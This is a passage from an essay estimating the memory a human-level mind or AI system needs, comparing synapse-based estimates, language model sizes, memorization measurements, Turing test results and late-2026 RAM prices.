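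That reduces the bandwidth a machine needs, but it also makes human memory sound more like Cannell's tree, in which a program follows one branch and ignores the others. The tree's drawback was its size. At ten gigabytes, Byrnes doesn't need this argument, because one card has time to read everything. At 100 gigabytes he needs it more, and using it requires him to assume that a machine can find the right piece of knowledge quickly without storing it in a much bulkier form.

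### Spare capacity and learning

The best reason to think a machine needs more memory than its knowledge takes up is that the extra memory may help it learn. Cannell pointed out that GPT-3 trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person's language areas receive. Larger networks generally learn more from the same data, so the brain may use its enormous number of synapses to make up for how little a person hears and reads. A brain can add synapses more easily than years of experience, whereas companies that train language models have plenty of text but find memory expensive.

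*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, similarly proposes that brains are extremely large networks that learn in very big steps. A network trained this way would perform poorly for a long time and memorise little of its training data, but would end up with general rules that work well in new situations. This would explain why people do so badly on memory tests despite having so many synapses. The piece is a proposal for an experiment, so for now this is only a possible explanation.

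The gap in sample efficiency may be smaller than the raw comparison suggests. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from June 2026, argues that people do not learn to drive in 30 hours, because they have already spent roughly two decades learning how the world works. That is a good reply to comparing a teenager's driving lessons with the whole training of a self-driving car, but it doesn't remove the gap in language, where Cannell had already counted many years of a person's experience.

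Byrnes said he had at first been sloppy about the difference between capacity and useful information. In his 2024 correction, he proposed a reason why spare capacity helps. A child who hears someone say "dog" while pointing at a spaniel could take the word to mean that particular animal, all animals, or anything brown and furry. If the brain keeps a faint record of each possibility, later examples can strengthen the right one. Byrnes suggested that most of the brain's capacity might hold a vast number of such guesses, nearly all of them wrong. Engineers could remove the wrong guesses from a trained network and keep a much smaller one, which would explain why training a large network and then shrinking it often works better than training a small one.

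A machine that never learned anything new could then do without the spare memory. But Byrnes thinks a human-level AI would have to keep learning while it works, so he can't discard the guesses altogether. He argues that updating them matters less than 1% of the time, and that the machine could use a compact version of its actual beliefs the rest of the time.

This addresses how fast the machine must read its memory better than how much memory it needs. If the machine rarely uses its guesses, it can keep them on a disk. But if it needs as many guesses as the brain has synapses, they would still fill tens of terabytes, far more than the disk in an ordinary gaming PC holds. Byrnes has to assume that the machine needs many fewer, and the 1% figure isn't evidence for or against that.

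Byrnes did argue that a network with so much redundancy ought to have a smaller equivalent that learns in the same way. Mathematicians can already calculate, without storing infinitely many parameters, what an infinitely large network of a certain kind would learn. The reader he was answering pointed out that this method compares every training example with every other, so a thousand times as many examples take a million times as long. This is a clear case of Cannell's trade, because the calculation saves memory but soon takes too long to be practical. Other methods might need less computation, but Byrnes didn't name one.

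In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025), he went further and guessed that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch as well as to run it. He offered no new argument about memory and referred readers to his earlier post. In a footnote, he wrote more cautiously that training on a single card might take many months and that he actually expected researchers to use something like ten data-centre processors. At 80 gigabytes each, these would give the system 800 gigabytes during training, eight times his upper limit for a person's knowledge.

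A reply to that post argued that the first systems of this new kind would be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and would run on large clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes expects the inefficient stage to be short. They disagree mostly about *F* and how long it stays above *L*, so the critic could be right about the first machines even if ten gigabytes is eventually enough.

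### What would settle it

A single machine would settle the matter in Byrnes's favour if it could do a scientist's work at human speed in 100 gigabytes or less, and learn an unfamiliar job from about as much instruction as a person gets. Years of failure to build such a machine would prove much less. A machine that only answered questions would leave the argument about spare capacity open.

Engineers can already test parts of the dispute by shrinking a large language model in stages. At each size they would measure how much calculation an answer takes and how many examples the network needs to learn something new. If the calculation per answer rises steeply as the network shrinks, Cannell is right that a more compact network needs more calculation. If the answers stay good but learning slows down, the spare capacity was there for learning. If neither happens until the network is hundreds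 of times smaller, most of the original size was unnecessary.

The equivalent test on a brain would be to record all the signals entering and leaving a small piece of cortex while an animal learns, and then look for the smallest program that responds and learns the same way. If a program could do this with a thousandth as many numbers as the tissue has synapses, and without much more calculation, a machine could leave out that much of the brain's redundancy, at least for that kind of tissue.

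## What the size of today's language models shows

Language models are the first machines whose broad intellectual ability people can compare with an exact size in bytes. Anyone can make this comparison for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for download. Some open-weight models of 2026 have more than a trillion parameters and take up between half a terabyte and a few terabytes, depending on the number of bits per parameter. Their size falls between Byrnes's estimate of 100 gigabytes and the 59 terabytes calculated from synapse sizes in rats.

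### What a running model keeps in RAM

A model that is answering questions needs RAM for its parameters, for a cache that grows with the length of the text, and for some overhead:

RAM = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network calculates two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", that it will need again when it processes later tokens. The cache stores these lists so that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them for each new word. Each layer divides its lists among several "heads", so:

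cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a third-party page about a model from the French company Mistral, puts the cache at 352 kilobytes per token. That corresponds to 88 layers, 8 heads and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number:

2 × 88 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 360,448 bytes per token

Mistral has not confirmed the layer figures, so this calculation is better treated as an illustration than as a description of the model. At 0.36 megabytes per token, a conversation of 1,000 tokens needs a cache of 0.36 gigabytes, and a text of a million tokens needs 360 gigabytes. Many users can share one copy of the parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache, which is roughly the machine's equivalent of working memory.

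The overhead takes less memory than the parameters. Mistral (2024) said an older model with 123 billion parameters needs 297 gigabytes when each parameter takes 16 bits. The parameters alone take 246 gigabytes, so the company seems to have allowed about a fifth more for everything else. Spheron's *Mistral Medium 3.5 GPU Requirements*, from a seller of cloud computing, adds 15% before counting the cache.

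Mistral published the parameters of a much larger model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. According to Mistral (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters, plus 1.6 billion for processing images.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters alone | With a fifth for overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 terabytes | 2.5 terabytes |
| 8 | 1.05 terabytes | 1.3 terabytes |
| 4 | 0.53 terabytes | 0.63 terabytes |

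Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported before the release that Mistral planned 8-bit and 4-bit versions for four to eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 processors. A B200 has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the 4-bit version and eight can hold the 8-bit version. Either set fits in a single large server, which has far more memory than a home computer but which many companies and universities could afford.

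For the previous model in the series, Mistral found that quantizing to four bits instead of eight made little difference on most work, but worsened performance on texts of more than about 64,000 tokens and, slightly, on images. A short test might not reveal either weakness.

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 5% of its parameters at each step. The network contains 128 specialised parts called experts, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that each step uses four of them and one more that is always active. Together with the network's non-expert parts, these amount to 52 billion active parameters. The whole trillion still has to be in RAM, because the next token may need different experts. The engineers made Cannell's trade in a commercial product, accepting a network twenty times larger than the part that runs at each step in order to save computation. The size of such a model therefore partly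 reflects the relative prices of memory and computation in 2026, and a designer who cared only about memory would have built something smaller.

### How many bits a parameter holds

A 2.1-terabyte file may contain much less than 2.1 terabytes of knowledge, as the earlier example of a network trained on a single word showed. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network has stored by training small networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A network can predict such a string better than chance only by memorising it.

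Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so each string contained 704 bits. After training, the team calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings using the network's predictions. A string that the network had memorised perfectly would take almost no bits.

bits stored = bits in the strings − bits still needed with the network's help

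They gave each network more and more strings until the number of bits stored stopped rising. The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and used the same design as GPT-2, an early language model. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 36,000 strings' worth. (A caption in the paper gives this network a capacity of 23.9 MB, but the number is in megabits. In bytes it is about three megabytes.)

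The networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits, and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the file size increased the amount stored by only 9%. Both averages are lower bounds on capacity, because the training method may not find the best settings. The only firm upper bound is the size of the file.

An earlier measurement, in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024), was lower. They trained networks on invented facts and found that the networks stored two bits per parameter, even when each parameter was only eight bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes), which they estimated was more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The networks could use the facts to answer questions, which is closer to what we mean by knowledge than reciting a random string.

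Newer experiments show how much the measured capacity depends on the method. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that engineers add to a finished model and train separately. The adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. Some other adapters scored zero because the measure counted a string only once the network had begun to memorise it, and training stopped before that happened for any string. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris's method with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Part of the reason may be that a network has to tell the examples apart before it can label them, and the measure doesn't count that first step.

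These experiments used far smaller networks than Mistral Large 4, which has 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest one in Morris's main experiment. If two to 3.5 bits per parameter also holds at that size, the model can store 260 to 460 gigabytes of information. Its 4-bit version takes up 525 gigabytes, not much more than the high end of that range. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have quantized models to fewer than two bits per parameter and kept much of their usefulness. This could happen even if the models had been storing as much as they could, because a model can lose many obscure facts before most users notice.

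Morris's 3.5 bits per parameter and the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues found measure different things. The synapse figure comes from the number of sizes that an observer with a microscope could distinguish, so the matching figure for a network is the 16 bits that each parameter takes up in the file. The 3.5 bits are what the network can return, and no one has measured that for a brain. Byrnes's estimate for the brain, however, comes to less than a hundredth of a bit per synapse, far below the several bits per parameter that an artificial network can return.

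One reason for the difference may be that language models are trained on enough text to fill their memory. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up about seven terabytes. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the model could hold 3.5 gigabytes. Even compressed to one bit per character, the text would take up 250 times that much space. The networks that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until their memory was full. Given more text, they memorised less of each passage and began to learn patterns that also applied to text they had never seen.

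### Comparing GPT-3 with a person again

These measurements can replace one of Byrnes's guesses, that GPT-3's knowledge would fit in 100 gigabytes. The rest of his calculation stays the same, so the estimate for a person is still a tenth of the amount GPT-3 holds.

| What the networks had to store | Bits per parameter | Capacity of GPT-3 | Byrnes's estimate for a person, redone |
|---|---|---|---|
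| Byrnes's guess | 4.6 | 100 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 | 77 gigabytes | 7.7 gigabytes |
| Invented facts (*Physics of Language Models*) | 2 | 44 gigabytes | 4.4 gigabytes |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 17 gigabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |

The figure for invented facts is the most suitable because Byrnes was comparing factual knowledge. Using it reduces his estimate by a little more than half, so his guess about GPT-3 was good. It doesn't support his other guess, that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person.

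Landauer's work suggests that this factor should be higher. The redone estimate of 4.4 gigabytes would fall to his 125 megabytes only if GPT-3 held about 3,500 times as much knowledge as a person about the subjects it covers. That is less extreme than it may sound, because GPT-3 trained on far more language than a person ever hears, and people forget much of what they hear. But if people know a great deal more than Landauer's tests showed, Byrnes's factor could still be about right.

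### How fast models are shrinking

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from a smaller model. They choose better training text, improve the network's design, and use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a large one. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to measure the combined effect. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores, divided by the number the model has. A model with 5 billion parameters that matches the scores of a reference model with 10 billion has a density of two.

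According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the best density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the model size needed for a given score falls to about a twelfth in a year.

The trend may not be so steep. The measure depends on benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by training a small model on material that resembles the tests. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) illustrates the trend by claiming that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on a common benchmark. That is a tenfold reduction over at least two years. If the measure doubled every three and a half months, the rate Li quotes, the size needed would fall more than a hundredfold in two years. Perhaps even smaller models could match the old one, but the example supports a much slower trend than that rate implies.

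The trend also can't continue for long. If the size needed to match Mistral Large 4 halved every 3.3 months for four years, a model with 44 million parameters would be enough. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up 22 megabytes, a little more than the 286 in Yudkowsky's claim can address. A model that small could not store most of the facts that Mistral Large 4 does.

Li tested whether the trend applies to facts. He wrote 1,400 questions, in seven grades of obscurity, about facts such as the year a little-known museum opened or the research field of a rarely cited scientist. He left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning. Someone who knows only that an institution opened in the last 500 years needs about nine bits to specify the year, and no improvement in a model's design can reduce that number.

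He then compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If factual knowledge had followed the density trend, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year on his questions. They gained about 1.6, which was not statistically different from zero. Size mattered much more. Across the 93 models he used for calibration, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. Among mixture-of-experts models, such as Mistral Large 4, the score depended more on total parameters than on the number active at each step.

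Li's method makes this pattern look somewhat more regular than it is, because he dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. He dropped them because such questions are often ambiguous, but the filter also removes some of the evidence against a link between size and knowledge. The absence of a trend over time is harder to attribute to this filter.

He also compared 30 models with and without extra time to reason before answering. Reasoning raised the average score by 2.3 points but didn't help on the most obscure questions. More computation could help a model retrieve a fact only if the model had already stored it.

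Language models need fewer and fewer parameters to reason and follow instructions, but not to store facts. This supports the view that a small memory will be enough, provided that the machine doesn't need to know nearly as much as a large language model. Most people couldn't answer Li's harder questions either. But he chose isolated facts, and much of what a scientist or an engineer knows is neither an isolated fact nor a general skill. Someone who has repaired pumps for twenty years has learned thousands of things about how pumps fail, and these partly follow from one another. We can't tell from either trend how far that kind of knowledge can be compressed.

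### Turing's billion bits

Turing expected a machine with 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, to do well at the imitation game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in close to its original form. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games.

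| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. With it, LLaMa passed, since interrogators did no better than chance at telling it from a person. Students took it for the person in 45% of games, and people recruited online did so in 65%.

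OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, but LLaMa-3.1-405B is open-weight and has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 810 gigabytes, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. At four bits each, they would fill about 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 times Turing's figure, but this quantization might have made the model less convincing.

LLaMa's pass shows that 810 gigabytes is enough, but not that Turing's 125 megabytes is too little. Some of the results suggest that LLaMa's size was not what mattered. The persona raised its score from 38% to 56% without changing any parameters, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that needs far less memory than Turing's estimate.

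The conversations also used little of the knowledge stored in a large model. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested the machine's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who gave a reason for their choice most often mentioned writing style. Some correctly identified the person because the person lacked knowledge that a machine would have had, so a large store of facts could even be a disadvantage.

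Turing's prediction was easier to satisfy than the test Jones and Bergen set. He said only that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time. LLaMa met that standard even without the persona, because interrogators were right in 62% of its games. They were right in 77% of the games with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, which missed Turing's mark by seven percentage points. ELIZA's result is better evidence of how hard people find the game than of how much memory a mind needs.

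Later results suggest that the pass was not specific to one language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that Finnish judges were right about a language model in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had predicted that the judges would do better than chance, because Finnish language and culture should be harder to imitate. The result is imprecise because there were only 36 games, but it is consistent with Turing's 70%.

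Testing Turing's number directly would require entering a very small model in the game, since 10^9 bits can hold only 250 million parameters at four bits each. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) has already used a model not much larger, Llama 3.2 1B, in its versions of the test, both with and without instructions to make typing errors and change its mind. The model's roughly one billion parameters would fill half a gigabyte at four bits each, four times Turing's figure. If a model of that size passed Jones and Bergen's game, the amount of memory known to be enough would fall about 400-fold.

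Some evidence also suggests that practice at imitation matters more than size. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to write replies in the style of a particular person, and asked 360 people to pick the real reply from a pair. Imitating a reply is easier than sustaining a conversation, so success would not count as passing Turing's test. But even before this training, an 8-billion-parameter model was nearly as good at the task as GPT-5 or a model with 397 billion parameters, and the training improved it.

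### Undisclosed sizes and knowledge kept elsewhere

The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes, so there is the least evidence about the most capable systems. Li used his questions to estimate those sizes, reasoning that a model must have more parameters if it knows more obscure facts. He put GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. At four to 16 bits per parameter, the range for GPT-5.5 corresponds to 0.75 to 30 terabytes.

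Even those ranges may be too narrow. Only two of the open models that Li used for calibration had more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for larger models depend on extrapolation. The method can also underestimate the size of a cautious model, because it treats declining to answer as not knowing. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, but Li thinks the second estimate is lower because Opus 4.8 declined to answer more often.

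A system can also keep knowledge outside its model's parameters. Jones and Bergen gave their models recent news stories before each conversation, because the events had happened after training. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through long tasks, can search the web for information or save notes to a file. It could then answer most of Li's questions without having the answers in its parameters. Such a system might need much less RAM than today's models but much more storage, with the rest of its knowledge on other people's computers. People use libraries too, so a human-level system can reasonably rely on outside sources. But looking things up takes time, and it works only if the system has enough knowledge to recognise what it needs.

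People disagree about whether any AI system of 2026 is human-level. *Condensing Law of Security Information* describes language models as working at the leading edge because they can find security flaws in software and solve open problems in mathematics. Byrnes instead requires a human-level AI to keep learning while it works. The parameters that Mistral released in October do not change while the model works, only when somebody trains it again.

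If the leading systems already have human-level intelligence, the first human-level program needed between about one and 30 terabytes of memory, and engineers can expect to reduce that. If they don't, they might lack a better way of learning that needs hardly any extra memory, or something like the brain's vast spare capacity, which would need a great deal more.

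## How wide the error bars are, and what such a guess can support

Most estimates of a mind's memory are single numbers, and few authors said how far off they might be.

| Date | Author | Method | What the figure estimates | Figure | Range the author gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Turing | Not stated | Capacity of the brain | 1.25 gigabytes | None (in 1950 he put others' estimates at 1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes) |
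| 1950 | Turing | Judging the task | Enough for five minutes of the imitation game | 125 megabytes | None |
| 1958 | Von Neumann | Adding up nerve impulses | What passes through a brain in a lifetime | 35 million terabytes | None |
| 1986 | Landauer | Testing what people retain | What an adult has learned | 125 megabytes | Several estimates of the same order of magnitude |
| 1998 | Moravec | Counting synapses | Capacity of the brain | 100 terabytes | None |
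| 1998 | Bostrom | Counting synapses | Capacity of the brain | 500 terabytes | Probably below 50,000 terabytes |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Listing the brain's parts | A copy of a brain, neuron by neuron | 8,000 terabytes | 30 megabytes to 3.1 × 10^14 terabytes, depending on detail |
| 2015 | AI Impacts | Reporting experts' views | What the brain stores | 10 to 100 terabytes | The figure is itself a range |
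| 2015 | Bartol and colleagues | Measuring synapses | Capacity of the brain | 59 terabytes | At least 4.7 bits per synapse |
| 2019 | Mollica and Piantadosi | Adding up what a speaker knows | Knowledge of English | 1.56 megabytes | 0.10 to 5.10 megabytes |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | Not stated | The leanest possible program | 16 megabytes | None |
| 2024 | Byrnes | Comparing a person with a language model | What an adult has learned | 100 gigabytes (10 in 2023) | The figure is an upper limit |
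| 2024 | Zheng and Meister | Measuring how fast people think and act | The most a person could ever need to store | 5 gigabytes | The figure is an upper limit |

Two of these figures are inferred from their authors' claims. The 59 terabytes is Bartol's 4.7 bits per synapse multiplied by 100 trillion synapses, and the 16 megabytes is the most memory that the 286 in Yudkowsky's claim can address. Von Neumann's figure is 2.8 × 10^20 bits, and rounding it down to 10^20 gives about 12 million terabytes.

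### Different quantities, and uncertainty about each

The figures differ partly because they estimate different things, and partly because each thing is hard to measure. Most of the spread comes from the choice of what to estimate. Estimates based on counts of synapses in the human brain mostly fall between 25 and 500 terabytes, a factor of 20. For what people retain, the lowest figure is about 50 megabytes, which is based on Landauer's learning rate with heavy forgetting, and Zheng and Meister's limit is 100 times as high. But 59 terabytes is nearly 500,000 times Landauer's figure.

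Better measurements won't close that gap, because one figure is a capacity and the other is an information content. Averaging them doesn't help either, because the result isn't an estimate of either quantity. The midpoint between 125 megabytes and 59 terabytes on a logarithmic scale is 86 gigabytes, which happens to be close to Byrnes's limit but doesn't support it.

Landauer was unusually clear about the accuracy he wanted. He asked whether human memory holds "millions, billions, or millions of billions of bits". In bytes, those are roughly 125 kilobytes, 125 megabytes and 125 terabytes, and the largest is close to Moravec's count of the synapses. On a logarithmic scale, "billions" is the nearest answer for anything between about 3 × 10^7 and 10^12 bits. Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits could therefore be 30 times too high or 1,000 times too low, and "billions" would still be the right choice.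 Even Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10^11 bits, counts as billions. Landauer's evidence is good enough for his question, but an engineer deciding how much memory to buy needs a much more precise answer.

### How errors combine

A count of synapses can in principle lead to an estimate of what a mind has learned, but only with a third factor for the share of the capacity that the brain puts to use:

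useful memory = synapses × bits per synapse × useful fraction

Suppose that we are 90% sure of each of these ranges:

| Factor | Range | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1.0 |
| Bits per synapse | 1 to 8 | 0.9 |
| Useful fraction | 0.001 to 1 | 3.0 |

The ranges are only illustrative. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 12.5 gigabytes, and multiplying the three highest gives 1,000 terabytes, so the extremes are nearly five orders of magnitude apart. That overstates the uncertainty, because all three factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges at once. A better method is to assume that the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. The widths then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

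√(1.0² + 0.9² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude

The estimate ranges from about 80 gigabytes to 160 terabytes, with 3.5 terabytes in the middle. The top of the range is about 2,000 times the bottom.

If neuroscientists determined the exact number of synapses and the bits in each one, the range would still be three orders of magnitude wide, because the useful fraction would be as uncertain as before. If they instead determined only the useful fraction, the range would shrink to 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about 22-fold. The work on spine sizes has therefore improved the part of the estimate that contributed least to the width of the range.

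Merkle saw this problem in 1988. He gave a wider range for the number of synapses, 10^13 to 10^15, but his main objection was that the brain is highly redundant, so its synapses need not all contribute to memory. The calculation supports his emphasis on redundancy, because using his synapse range widens the result only from 3.3 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

The assumed range for the useful fraction may also be far too narrow. If Landauer was right and the brain's capacity is 59 terabytes, people use about two millionths of it. Lowering the bottom of the range from a thousandth to a millionth widens the result to more than six orders of magnitude. A smaller fault is that the lognormal curve allows a 5% chance that the fraction is more than one, which is impossible. Another is that the errors may not be independent. A brain with more synapses might simply have more duplicates, so a high count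 would go with a low useful fraction and the two errors would partly cancel.

With ranges this wide, extra digits have no meaning. The difference between 59 and 60 terabytes is less than a hundredth of an order of magnitude, and the only reason to write 59 is to let readers check the multiplication. Mollica and Piantadosi give a total of 12,481,447 bits, but their upper bound is 51 times their lower one, so "about a megabyte or two" would be as informative.

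Agreement between estimates adds little if they share the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose two teams make the calculation above. If all their errors were independent, averaging the results on a logarithmic scale would narrow the range from 3.3 orders of magnitude to 2.3. But if both teams use the same guess for the useful fraction, the average still has a range of 3.1 orders, and averaging ten such estimates narrows it only to 3.0. Nearly all published synapse counts treat every synapse as useful, so they can agree closely and still overstate what people know by a factor of thousands.

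Turing and Landauer both arrived at 10^9 bits by unrelated methods, but Turing's figure was for a five-minute conversation and Landauer's was for a lifetime of learning. The match is a coincidence, so it doesn't make either estimate more credible.

### What the memory would cost

A rough figure is good enough when every value in its range leads to the same conclusion. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that AI Impacts prepared its storage estimate partly for a use like this. The economist Robin Hanson, who was writing a book about a society of emulated minds, wanted to know how slowly the slowest would run. Halving a mind's speed halves the cost of its computation, but the mind still needs the same amount of memory. Slowing down therefore stops saving much money once memory is the larger expense, so the slowest minds should run at about the speed where the two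 costs are equal.

Hanson put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. This range is eight orders of magnitude wide, but it hardly affects the answer to his question, because a mind at either end would miss nearly everything that happened in the society. If the society lasted a thousand years, a mind at the slow end would experience about a third of a millisecond of it, and a mind at the fast end about nine hours.

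Hanson reasonably used disk prices, because a mind that slow can wait for a disk. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* also used disk prices to estimate the cost of storing everything in a human brain. It multiplied 10 to 100 terabytes by the 2015 price of $30 a terabyte and got $300 to $3,000, or at most seven cents an hour over five years. A machine that thinks at human speed also needs RAM, which is far more expensive.

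At the end of November 2026 the cheapest 64 gigabytes of fast desktop memory in a list of American sale prices cost $899, according to TechRadar's *Last-minute Cyber Monday RAM deals 2026* (2026). That is about $14 a gigabyte, or $14,000 a terabyte:

10 to 100 terabytes × $14,000 = $140,000 to $1.4 million

Over five years, this comes to between $3.20 and $32 an hour.

| Estimate | Memory | On disk, at 2015 prices | In RAM, at late 2026 prices |
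|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 125 megabytes | less than a cent | $1.75 |
| Byrnes (2023) | 10 gigabytes | $0.30 | $140 |
| Byrnes (2024) | 100 gigabytes | $3 | $1,400 |
| Synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes | $1,800 | $830,000 |
| Moravec | 100 terabytes | $3,000 | $1.4 million |

These prices cover only the memory. A desktop computer has no room for 100 terabytes of RAM, and the processors and the links between them would add a lot to the cost. AI processors use a faster kind of memory, called high-bandwidth memory. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the newest version in 2027. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so 100 terabytes would cost $2.4 million to $4.4 million, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte.

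All these RAM prices reflect a severe shortage. A 32-gigabyte kit that sold for $100 to $200 in October 2025 cost at least $430 in late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The lowest priced RAM in 2026* (2026). Demand from AI data centres is the main cause. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of chip used for RAM, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments were about 4% higher, so buyers were paying about 4.5 times as much per byte.

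Memory prices don't look likely to fall soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two or three quarters. The market research firm TrendForce expects prices to keep rising in 2027, though more slowly, and the quarterly forecasts that EconoTimes lists add up to an increase of 8% to 31% over the year. Storage is getting more expensive too. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that the price of flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, will rise by 15% to 20% in one quarter, and Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026) reports that hard disk prices are also rising. AI Impacts' figure of $300 to $3,000 may therefore be too low today even for storage.

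If a human-level machine could need either 100 gigabytes or 59 terabytes of memory, the cost of that memory is uncertain by a factor of 590. The estimates therefore can't support a budget, since even a tripling of the price, which is only half an order of magnitude, matters a great deal to anyone buying a computer.

They can support a weaker conclusion, that the price of memory alone wouldn't stop a large company from running a human-level machine unless the machine has to copy the brain in much more detail than its synapses. In a post from earlier the same year, Grace (2015) argued that somebody would build such a machine by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, because a machine that lasted three years and replaced a worker paid $50 an hour would be worth about that much. Even during a shortage, 59 terabytes of RAM costs less than that. Companies that run data centres buy far more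 memory, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Whether a private individual could afford the memory depends on which estimate is right.

### What date the estimates imply

Forecasters who wait for hardware to match the brain need to know how fast prices fall. If the price of memory falls tenfold every *y* years, and the estimate of the memory needed is wrong by *k* orders of magnitude, the forecast date is wrong by:

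*k* × *y* years

AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) found that disk prices had fallen tenfold about every 4.6 years since 1955. At that rate, a tenfold error in the memory estimate moves the date by less than five years, which is tolerable for a forecast several decades ahead. But it also reports that prices had not dropped substantially since 2011, so the 4.6-year figure was already a poor guide to the near future.

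The price of RAM has followed a similar path. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, it fell tenfold about every five years from 1957 to 2020. From 2010 it fell much more slowly, and a tenfold drop would take 14 years at the rate in one dataset and 18.5 years at the rate in another.

| Price trend | Error in the date if the estimate is wrong tenfold | Error if it is wrong by 3.3 orders of magnitude |
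|---|---|---|
| Disk, 1955 to 2015 | 4.6 years | 15 years |
| RAM, 1957 to 2020 | 5 years | 16 years |
| RAM since 2010 | 14 to 18.5 years | 46 to 61 years |

While prices are rising, as they were in 2026, the method gives no date at all.

Moravec made the best-known forecast of this kind. In 1998 he predicted that machines with enough speed and memory to match the brain would be available for about $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. His target was 100 million MIPS and 100 terabytes.

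Moravec's forecast was fairly accurate for speed but far too optimistic for memory. Grace converted his 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes considered, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The card costs more than $1,000 but much less than $10,000. At $14 a gigabyte, $1,000 buys 71 gigabytes of RAM, and Moravec said the brain holds 1,400 times that much. Adjusting for inflation, which has roughly halved the value of $1,000 since 1998, reduces the gap to a factor of about 700. His memory forecast assumed that computers would keep having one megabyte for each MIPS, but memory grew more slowly than speed.

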